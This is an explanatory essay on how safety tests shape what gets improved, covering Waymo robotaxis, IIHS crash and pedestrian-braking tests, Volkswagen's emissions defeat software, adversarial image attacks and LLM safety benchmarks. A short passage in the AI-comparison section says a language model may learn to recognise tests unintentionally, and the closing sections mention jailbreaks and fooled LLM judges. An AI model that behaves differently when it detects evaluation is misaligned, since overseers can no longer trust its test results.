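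An independent study by IIHS also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but it found a smaller reduction. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% below the human rate. The city results differ sharply from Waymo's own. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

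The two analyses cover different periods and count different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, which is close to Waymo's figure. But the choice of which crashes to count changes where the cars appear to need the most improvement. IIHS could do the calculation only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

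### November 2026 in San Francisco

Waymo had two kinds of trouble in California in November 2026, one on freeways and one in storms.

The state temporarily barred Waymo's cars from freeways after a series of incidents. In one, three driverless cars entered an active construction zone. In another, a car tried to pass police vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company as saying the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

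A storm hit the Bay Area the day after the ban, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped its service on Wednesday 18 November because of heavy rain and local flooding. NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) recounts that cars had stalled in the rain that week and caused disruption. On Sunday 22 November, Waymo announced that it would stop again at four the next morning, ahead of another storm and the year's highest tides. City officials were asking people to avoid unnecessary travel.

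Driving in good weather could have exposed the freeway problems, since construction zones and police blockades are as common in sunshine as in rain. These incidents would not show up in the published crash comparison because none of them involved a crash. The human benchmark also excludes freeways. For early warning, a regulator would have needed a record of wrong manoeuvres that happened to cause no harm.

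No one could have predicted the stalled cars from miles driven in dry weather. Waymo's cars have also driven through several wet San Francisco winters and met flash floods elsewhere, but a crash rate per million miles averages a few hours of flooding into months of ordinary driving. It also treats crashes as separate events, whereas a flood can stop many cars in the same few streets at once, just when ambulances and fire engines need to get through. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars struggled at the unlit junctions and blocked traffic until the company temporarily suspended the service.

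### Is it safe enough to stop?

Starting in easy conditions is a reasonable way to develop something dangerous, for much the same reasons as in DARPA's races. California also required controlled testing before road testing. On the streets where Waymo began, its cars have so far injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. Requiring Waymo to wait until its cars could handle snow would have delayed that benefit.

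The Uber crash in Tempe doesn't refute this defence, but it shows that starting in easy conditions works only if the developer knows what those conditions leave out and protects people in some other way in the meantime. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will have gaps, but it faulted Uber for failing to protect people from gaps it could have anticipated.

For bad weather, that protection is to stop driving. TNW reports that Waymo compared this to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass until the rain eases. Avoiding harm in this way is a safety property that developers can test, and it involves two abilities. Staff can watch the forecast and call the fleet in, as they did on 23 November. A car already caught in bad conditions must detect them itself and find a place to stop out of the way. A car that stalls in a flooded street or blocks a dark junction has failed to do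 this, even if nobody gets hurt. If a company always calls its fleet in early, it learns little about whether its cars can stop safely on their own.

Stopping is also a problem for passengers. Waymo argues on its blog that people need transport most in winter. If the service stops whenever the roads are bad, its passengers will stay at home or travel with a human driver in the most dangerous conditions of the year. A few days of this in San Francisco may not matter much, but it would happen far more often in Denver or Minneapolis.

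### Starting in the snow

Some operators run driverless vehicles in places with snowy winters. May Mobility, a smaller driverless shuttle company, has run vans in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, since 2022, and later began a service in Eden Prairie, a suburb of Minneapolis. By December 2025, the Eden Prairie vans had given nearly 20,000 free rides between 127 fixed stops. If the test location determined how well vehicles handle weather, these vans should be unusually good in snow.

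The Eden Prairie vans still depended heavily on people. They drove themselves about 60% of the time, with an operator on board. Humans did all the driving during a snowstorm on 9 December 2025. They also took over on very cold days, because the sensors' rated range stops at 0°F (about −18°C). The site's engineer, Mark Schmelzle, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the vans most often needed help working out exactly where they were. Snowbanks make this harder because their edges move, unlike building walls.

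So a snowy location does little to make a company solve winter driving if a person takes over whenever it snows. May Mobility could run its service without solving that problem, just as Uber could test in Tempe without predicting the movements of pedestrians outside crosswalks. Its engineers did learn something useful from the pilots, which was what winter conditions the vans handle badly. But the pilots are small and May Mobility doesn't have Waymo's resources, so the comparison can't show how a company of Waymo's size would have done if it had started in Minneapolis.

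### When the weather limits are part of the licence

In the United States, Waymo largely decides for itself when the weather is too bad to drive, whereas the European Union treats this as a matter for the authorities. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, a manufacturer needs type approval for an automated driving system, meaning that an authority must approve the design before the vehicles go into use. TNW explains that the regulation's definition of the operational design domain expressly includes environmental restrictions, so the weather limits are part of what the authority approves. When the vehicle reaches one of these limits, it must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, a reasonably safe state such as standing still.

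The regulation lets a company leave snow out of its car's operational design domain, in which case approval gives the company no reason to work on driving in snow. But the car must still recognise when snow begins to exceed its limits, and then stop safely. In the model of effort, stopping for snow must therefore have a weight above zero, even if driving in snow has none. How much this protects people depends on what inspectors accept as a safe state, because a car that has stopped in rising water isn't safe.

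Arizona adopted part of the same idea in March 2018, less than three weeks before the Tempe crash. Companies that tested with nobody inside had to state in writing that their cars could reach a minimal risk condition. The NTSB found that the state had no process for checking these statements. Uber did not have to make such a statement because its cars always had an operator.

Munich will be an early test of the European approach. Waymo planned to start mapping the city in autumn 2026 and wants to offer rides by late 2027. Germany's approval authority gives a ceiling of 1,500 a year across the EU for fully automated vehicles approved in small series. TNW notes that no approval yet covers driving in a Bavarian winter. Waymo could apply for an approval that excludes snow and suspend the service whenever it snowed. Passengers might then push Waymo harder than the regulation does to make its cars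 drive in snow.

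## Do carmakers build the protection that is tested?

Ordinary cars give cleaner evidence than driverless taxis of how testing affects safety. In three cases, testers covered one condition but not a very similar one: a crash on the driver's side but not the passenger's, a pedestrian in daylight but not in darkness, and a diesel engine in the laboratory but not on the road. Each time, somebody later measured the omitted condition, and testers then added it.

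### The other front corner

In 2012 IIHS, the insurers' research body, introduced its small overlap test. A car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front, much like clipping a tree. The impact misses most of the structure that protects people in a head-on crash. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about 10% of the vehicles first tested earned a good rating, the highest of four, and 40% earned a poor one. Carmakers responded by strengthening the passenger compartment and, in many cases, lengthening the side airbags. By June 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

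IIHS ran the test on the driver's side only, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| Model | Provisional passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
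|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | good | similar structural performance |
| 2015 Buick Encore | acceptable | almost identical structural performance, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | acceptable | slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | acceptable | substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | marginal | substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
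| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

When the engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their makers probably used a stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only, which would not be visible.

Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's footwell. Two crashes of the same model also never have identical results. These factors could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but they probably don't explain a torn-off pillar.

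The engineers also tested the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V in IIHS's older moderate overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width. Both cars did about as well as on the driver's side. Testers in right-hand-drive countries run a similar test on the opposite side, so carmakers who sell the same model worldwide have a reason to protect both sides in that kind of crash. But carmakers faced the small overlap test only from IIHS and only on the driver's side, and in that crash the same RAV4 protected mainly the driver.

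Immature technology can't explain this, since Toyota had already solved the problem on the driver's side. The case is a little weaker because the check involved only two cars, and because IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. Carmakers may have meant to close some of the gap later. Three of the seven SUVs also performed about the same structurally on both sides, although nobody was rating the passenger's side, so the untested side isn't always less protected.

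### After IIHS rated the passenger's side

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its top award for 2018. IIHS's *On the right side* (2017) reports that ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating in the first round. None had the severe structural weaknesses of the worst SUVs, and the main problem was airbags that let the passenger's head slip past. Many of the cars had improved passenger airbags. Becky Mueller, who led the research, thought carmakers had designed them for this test and for one that the government was considering.

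The midsize car round can't be compared directly with the 2016 round, which tested small SUVs. But FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018) reported a round of small SUVs the following April, in which five of seven earned a good rating, compared with one of seven in 2016.

Pickups took longer to improve. Automotive World's *Most pickups need better passenger side protection* lists one poor and five marginal ratings among 11 crew-cab models (those with a full back seat). AutoTrader.ca's *IIHS rates pickup trucks in passenger side small overlap crashes* (2019) quotes IIHS as saying pickups had also been slow to improve on the driver's side. By March 2023, about five and a half years after the passenger-side ratings began, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

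The new structures seem to save lives. A driver in a car with a good driver-side rating is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a car with a poor rating. The benefit is probably larger in small overlap crashes, but American crash records don't identify them, so the figure covers all frontal crashes. IIHS has not made the same calculation for passengers.

Carmakers did not apply what they had learned very widely, though. The Toyota Tacoma's crew cab earned an acceptable passenger-side rating in 2019. According to IIHS's *News releases* for June 2022, the extended cab, a different body on the same truck, was rated marginal, or poor if Toyota built it before November 2021.

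The back seat is a more striking example. For most of its history, the moderate overlap test used one dummy, in the driver's seat, and by 2016 most models had been earning good ratings for more than a decade. In 2022 IIHS added a dummy the size of a small woman in the seat behind the driver. TFLcar's *IIHS Updates Front Overlap Crash Test to Measure Rear Passenger Injuries* reported that only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good overall rating in the updated test. The main change was that IIHS now measured what happened in the back seat in the same kind of crash. Four years later, IIHS (2026) gave no minivan an award and said that minivans still did not protect people in the back seat well.

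### A pedestrian in the dark

Automatic braking for pedestrians is more like the technology in a driverless taxi. Software searches camera images for people, often with help from radar, and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time.

IIHS began rating these systems in 2019, testing them only in daylight, and soon required a high rating for its awards. At the start, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered one, and one in five earned the top rating. Two years later, nearly nine in ten offered one, and nearly half of the systems earned the top rating.

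Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined nearly 1,500 real crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. She chose models on which the system was optional, so that she could compare otherwise identical cars with and without it (Cicchino, 2022, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*). IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that, overall, cars with the system hit pedestrians 27% less often. For about 650 of the crashes, she also knew the lighting and the speed limit. The system reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. It also made no difference where the limit was 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning (IIHS, 2022).

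About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen at night, and IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) reports that more than a third happen on unlit roads. The ratings had rewarded carmakers for pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) that had no measurable effect on those roads.

This case is weaker evidence of cause than the passenger's side, because darkness really is harder for a camera. Many of the cars in Cicchino's study also went on sale before the daylight ratings began. Still, the choice of daylight did affect which designs looked good. When IIHS ran trial tests on eight small SUVs, a Volkswagen Taos that used only radar did essentially as well in the dark as by day, but it had the worst daytime result of the eight. A daylight rating gave Volkswagen no credit for a system that darkness didn't affect. (Radar was no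 guarantee of success at night either. Two cars with only cameras did about as well as three that had both.)

### The night test and what followed

IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) introduced ratings for how well cars brake for pedestrians on a track darker than a night with a full moon. An adult dummy either crosses in front of a car traveling at 12 or 25 mph or walks along the edge of the lane as the car approaches at 25 or 37 mph. Engineers repeat each run five times on dry pavement with low beams, and again with high beams. IIHS left out a scenario from its daytime test in which a child runs out from between parked cars, because few children die in pedestrian crashes at night.

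Of the first 23 vehicles IIHS tested at night, four earned the top rating, seven the second-highest, eight a basic rating and four no credit. In daylight, 19 of the same 23 had earned one of the top two ratings. IIHS made the night rating part of its top award for 2023 and merged the day and night tests in 2024.

The best before-and-after comparison is in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), for which the American Automobile Association tested newer versions of four models it had tested in 2019. An adult dummy crossed an unlit track in front of a car travelling at 25 mph with its low beams on. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy.

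| Model | 2019 test, ordinary clothing | 2025 test, ordinary clothing | 2025 test, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Within about three years of the night ratings, these models went from never avoiding the dummy in the dark to avoiding it in 12 of 20 runs. In March 2026, IIHS gave its top award to 45 models, all of which needed a good rating in the combined day and night test.

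The night test probably explains part of the improvement, but it's impossible to say how much. Before the test began, IIHS had noticed that some of the newest systems worked better in the dark. AAA had publicised the problem in 2019, and in March 2022 IIHS asked the federal government to require braking that works at night, so carmakers also had a possible law to consider. Headlights also affect how well the systems work at night, and IIHS had rated those since 2016. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 test runs with 212 vehicles. On average, the systems could stop in time from below 67 km/h by day or at night with high beams, but only from below 49 km/h at night with low beams.

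Some carmakers do appear to have built protection that works mainly under the conditions of the new test. The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear a black shirt and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests with an adult dummy in other clothes, including dark ones with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, like those on road workers' uniforms. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at all for the dummy with reflective strips, under any lighting, although the CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in the night test. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one.

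AAA found a similar failure in the Honda Accord, which failed all five night runs when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, though it had handled the same clothing perfectly by day. The Tesla and the Malibu did better with the clothing than without it. Only some systems have this weakness, so training for a dummy in dark clothes does not automatically cause it. But people wear high-visibility clothing to be seen, and carmakers could earn a high rating without checking for the weakness.

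No one yet knows whether the night test has saved lives. The largest study of real crashes is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the American road safety regulator. It found that pedestrian braking reduced injury crashes with people outside vehicles by 8.5%, with a margin of error from about 4% to 13%. That is far below Cicchino's 27%, perhaps partly because PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters. Braking for other cars reduced rear-end crashes by 49%. PARTS detected no difference in the effect of pedestrian braking between older and newer systems or between light and dark, but it had few cases. Its data also end in 2023, too early to include many cars designed with the night test in mind.

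### Diesel engines in the laboratory

Until 2017, a new diesel car had to meet Europe's limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, only in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers through the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds that every carmaker knew to the second. The test covered 11 km in about 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration, at a room temperature between 20 and 30°C.

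Between 2000 and 2014 the European Union cut its limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars from 0.50 to 0.08 grams per kilometre, a fall of 84%. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that emissions on real roads fell by only about 40%. In 2014 it collected measurements from portable instruments on 15 new diesel cars, and average emissions were about seven times the newest limit. A few of the cars were much cleaner, which suggests that the makers of the others could have done better with existing technology.

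The same group had commissioned the US road tests that exposed Volkswagen. In September 2015 the American environmental regulator accused the company of installing software that detected an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive. The cars ran their full emissions controls only during the test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

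Most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions did not depend on detecting the test, because a carmaker could design the emissions controls to work well at the laboratory's speeds and temperatures. Volkswagen did something similar even in its repaired cars, where the updated software ran the controls fully only between 15 and 33°C, although much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that such a restriction was in principle unlawful.

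From September 2017 new models also had to pass a test on public roads, and from September 2019 every new car did too. The test takes 90 to 120 minutes and covers town, country and motorway driving, with portable instruments on the car and temperatures allowed down to −7°C. Regulators at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but later tightened this.

Carmakers responded quickly, mainly with larger or better-controlled systems that inject a urea solution into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. In 2019 ADAC, the German motoring club, found that diesels approved under the new rules emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxide on the road than earlier cars that had met the same laboratory limit. The European Commission had started work on a road test in 2011, well before the scandal, so designing the test took longer than meeting it.

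It is harder to tailor a car to the road test, because engineers don't know the exact route, traffic or weather in advance. But the test can still miss some pollution. In 2020 the campaign group Transport & Environment reported on two new diesel models whose soot filters clean themselves every few hundred kilometres by burning off the collected soot. During cleaning, which a two-hour test drive can easily miss, the number of particles in the exhaust rose to more than 1,000 times the normal level.

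### How far AI resembles cars

Carmakers usually wait for a new generation to change a car's structure, so the Forester that did badly in 2016 kept its marginal rating through the 2018 model year. AI developers can retrain a model for a new test within weeks. AI models should therefore improve sooner after a test changes, but it is also cheaper and faster to fit them narrowly to the test.

Cars don't learn from being tested, either. Crashing one RAV4 doesn't make the next one safer unless engineers change the design, whereas an AI model's score can rise merely because the model is familiar with the type of task. Volkswagen's engineers also had to write the software that recognised a test, but a language model may learn to recognise one without anybody intending it.

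The untested conditions in these three cases were also easy to identify, such as a crash at the car's other front corner or a test in the dark. Even so, IIHS took four years to publish tests of the second corner and three to add tests in the dark, although it had no cars of its own to sell. Any rule for choosing AI tests has to deal with missing conditions that are harder to identify.

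## What did small-perturbation tests do for research on robust image recognition?

Image recognition researchers spent more than a decade working on small perturbations, a hard condition that real attackers rarely have a reason to create. Carmakers did almost the opposite when they neglected conditions that were common on real roads but missing from the tests.

The work began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues slightly changed photographs that a leading image classifier had labelled correctly and got wrong labels. The two versions usually looked the same to a person. An adversarial example is any input designed to make a model err, but most research has focused on slightly altered copies of images that the model had labelled correctly.

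### Eight steps per colour value

The most popular version of the test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The attacker may change each of these 3,072 values by at most 8, or about 3% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

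Researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so they write the limit as ε = 8/255. If δ is the list of changes, the rule is

max |δ_i| ≤ ε

The left-hand side, the largest single change, is called the L-infinity norm of δ.

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes. Researchers can't try every change, because each of an image's 3,072 values has up to 17 options. Instead, they run attack programs that search for a change that makes the model misclassify the image, and they count the images for which the search fails. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more images.

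### How this became the standard test

Attacks were cheap from early on. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error of a model with parameters θ on an image x whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error, and the method moves every value by the full ε in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

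Small-perturbation tests were also easy to score. A horse whose pixels have changed by 3% is presumably still a horse, so nobody has to relabel the image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the small-perturbation problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and had hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Ian Goodfellow co-authored both the 2018 paper and the earlier one with Shlens and Szegedy.

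Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the test into a training goal:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the change that most increases the model's error L, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that error. In practice, the training program attacks each image in several small steps, keeping every value within its limit, and then trains the model on the altered image, a method called adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached a robust accuracy of 46%, and they invited other researchers to try to break it.

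RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, made results easy to compare. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classified correctly after the earlier attacks, and ranks models by the share of images they still classify correctly at the end. The organisers kept the perturbation limit of 8/255 from earlier work.

The leaderboard's rules excluded classifiers that make random choices, that give attackers no usable gradient, or that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Standard attacks often fail on such models even when the models aren't robust, so their scores would have been unreliable. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the exclusions could bias the leaderboard. Researchers who wanted a place on it had a reason to choose defences that standard attacks could test reliably.

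The literature on adversarial examples grew very large. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, kept a list of papers that had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list with an automatic classifier, which had found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. Both counts include other topics, such as tampering with training data and attacks on language models, so fewer of the papers are about tiny changes to images.

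### Who would attack like this?

By 2018, many papers presented defences against tiny image changes as a contribution to security. Gilmer and colleagues examined more than 50 of them and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a small limit. They then looked for a real attacker who would face those restrictions.

Gilmer and colleagues first sorted attackers by what they are free to do. The most restricted must make changes that nobody can detect. Others may change an image visibly as long as it keeps its content, or may supply any input that looks innocent to a bystander. Some only have to deliver a particular message or program, and some have no restrictions. Gilmer and colleagues then matched each level of freedom to products and services that people already had reasons to attack.

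| Target | What limits the attacker | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks pirated boxing broadcasts | viewers must still be able to follow the match | crop the picture or film a television screen |
| Spam filter | the advertisement must get through | design a new message or image from scratch |
| Malware detector | the program must still work | rewrite or encrypt the code |
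| Camera system looking for banned visitors | guards must not become suspicious | wear any convincing disguise, or send whichever member of the group the system misses |
| Face lock on a stolen phone | almost nothing | hold up anything that might open it |

In all of these cases, the attacker could succeed with a change that people could detect. A subtler change might help an attacker avoid discovery for longer, but an attacker who couldn't make it work would use a more obvious one.

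Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples that earlier papers had used to justify the rules. The most common was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers must deal with missing signs anyway. Another was a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank clerk who compared the image with the payment would soon notice the difference, so an ordinary forgery would probably work better.

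Even when an attacker needs to stay unnoticed, the limit on pixel values is a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it can change many colour values by far more than the limit of 8.

In a small experiment for their critique, Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry's defended model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken the model under the standard rules, but its accuracy was 0% when an attacker could change the background freely, as long as the digit stayed readable. Drawing a line across the image at random angles also worked, and took a median of six tries. Mądry and colleagues had never claimed protection against such changes, but someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter could easily make them.

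Many defences against tiny changes make the model err more often on ordinary images, which can help an attacker who keeps submitting unaltered pictures until the model makes a mistake. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. He argued that attackers care less about how many errors exist than about how easy they are to find and repeat, and that developers should estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers of the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time.

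Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the number of papers shows how much clear rules help follow-up research. But the best solutions had come from training directly on the measure, and they did not seem to protect against other kinds of attack. In 2018, visible changes that preserve an image's content were still largely unexplored.

This fits the claim that a convenient test attracts research effort, but it doesn't show what the same researchers would otherwise have studied. Many were curious about why neural networks make such strange mistakes, and some later added security as a justification. The field has also broadened. Waseda's August 2026 additions include work on misread traffic signs and on clothing that hides people from cameras.

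### What the research achieved

Researchers became much better at testing defences. Carlini recalls in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* (2020) that he, Anish Athalye and David Wagner examined the defences at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Most only made harmful changes harder for the usual programs to find, without making the models more robust, and slightly modified programs found them. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that had failed such re-examination. Because of such failures, RobustBench runs several attacks itself and invites outsiders to design new ones for particular models.

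The defended models improved too. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from Mądry's 46% in 2017 to 66.56% in March 2021. In 2024, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining the model. The method replaces small fluctuations in the model's internal signals with the average signal, which removes some of what an attacker can exploit and loses little useful information. The 75.28% score was still the highest among the 98 models that Bunzel (2026) analysed in *VanillaBench*, none newer than 2024.

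Defended models are less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel reports that the record model gets 93.6% of these images right, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. On average, the 98 defended models were about 12 percentage points behind that best model and about 7.6 points behind undefended models of the same or similar design. Based on these figures, and assuming that an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong, the record model is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the ten most robust models were 13 points behind the best undefended one, even though the perturbation limit there is only 4/255.

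Some researchers wanted a proof instead of a score that the next attack might lower. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had a classifier judge many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and took its most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change shorter than

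R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, so this guarantee would not cover everything the standard test allows. Because the method depends on random noise, RobustBench's restrictions also appear to exclude it in its usual form, although the leaderboard accepts other models with provable guarantees.

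More computing power alone is unlikely to make image recognition fully robust to small perturbations. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained models of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and reached 74% robust accuracy. They predicted from the trend that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Even matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

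Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would also score about 90% on this test, based on a small study in which they showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The test is easy to score because it assumes that a slightly altered horse is still a horse, but this is not always true at 8/255.

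### Does it help in fog?

Fog is much more likely to affect a car's camera than an attacker who adjusts individual pixels. Croce and colleagues made separate leaderboards for conditions like fog, using images with artificial noise, blur, snow and similar damage. The score is the average accuracy over all types and strengths of damage, not the accuracy in the worst case an attacker could find.

Protection against tiny changes carries over to some other kinds of image change but not all, so it matters that researchers concentrated on the wrong attacker. RobustBench cites studies in which training against one type of change helped against others. But *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training made models better at handling noise and blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. The paper's explanation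 is that adversarial training teaches a model to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark. Noise and blur mainly damage the fine detail, whereas fog changes the broad patterns.

Work on small perturbations made performance in fog worse, which is a negative spillover in the earlier model of effort. A developer who optimized for the small-perturbation score could end up with a worse system for foggy roads, and would not find out without testing in fog.

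Artificial fog only approximates real conditions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, such as a switch to photographs that other people had collected later. Training on larger and more varied sets of images was the main exception to the general lack of progress on natural changes.

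### A fair minimum

The usual defence of the test is that it sets a minimum standard. People can still recognise a horse after a tiny change to its pixels, so a model that really understood images should recognise it too. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attackers can often push a model with better-than-human accuracy far below the level of the most uninformed person. They see robustness as a measure of progress that ordinary accuracy doesn't capture.

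Croce and colleagues call resistance to tiny changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They are right if the aim is a model that no content-preserving change can fool, since an attacker could try tiny changes. But a safe product may not need this resistance. A car that stops safely when a sign is missing also has some protection against an altered sign, and its developers may save more lives by improving how it handles fog than how it handles tiny changes.

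Another advantage of the toy problem is that everyone can agree on whether an attack worked. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that researchers lost this when they moved on to language models. An attack on an image model succeeds if the change is within the limit and the label is wrong. An attack on a language model succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker may write any text. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge the answers, and that judge can be wrong or be fooled itself. They also have to check that a defence hasn't made the model useless, since a model that refuses every request would look safe. Companies also often update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

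Rando and colleagues consider the reply that this is progress because researchers are finally studying real attackers instead of artificial ones, as Gilmer and colleagues had urged. They accept that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even when nobody can measure it precisely. But for scientific understanding, they want more work on narrow problems with exact rules, and they doubt that researchers who can't solve those will solve broader ones. Both groups ask researchers to say whether a test is meant to address real dangers or to advance scientific understanding. A perturbation limit of 8/255 is easier to defend as a way to study how neural networks fail than as a way to make a particular product secure.

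## Which dangers do safety benchmarks for language models and agents cover?

Anyone who builds a safety benchmark for language models has to decide which dangers to include, because no single number defines the harm a model can do. Image recognition researchers could define their hard condition with one number, 8/255. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

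### What 210 benchmarks look for

The reviewers sorted the benchmarks using a grid from risk management that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| known and understood | 170 | biased answers to set phrases, a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) |
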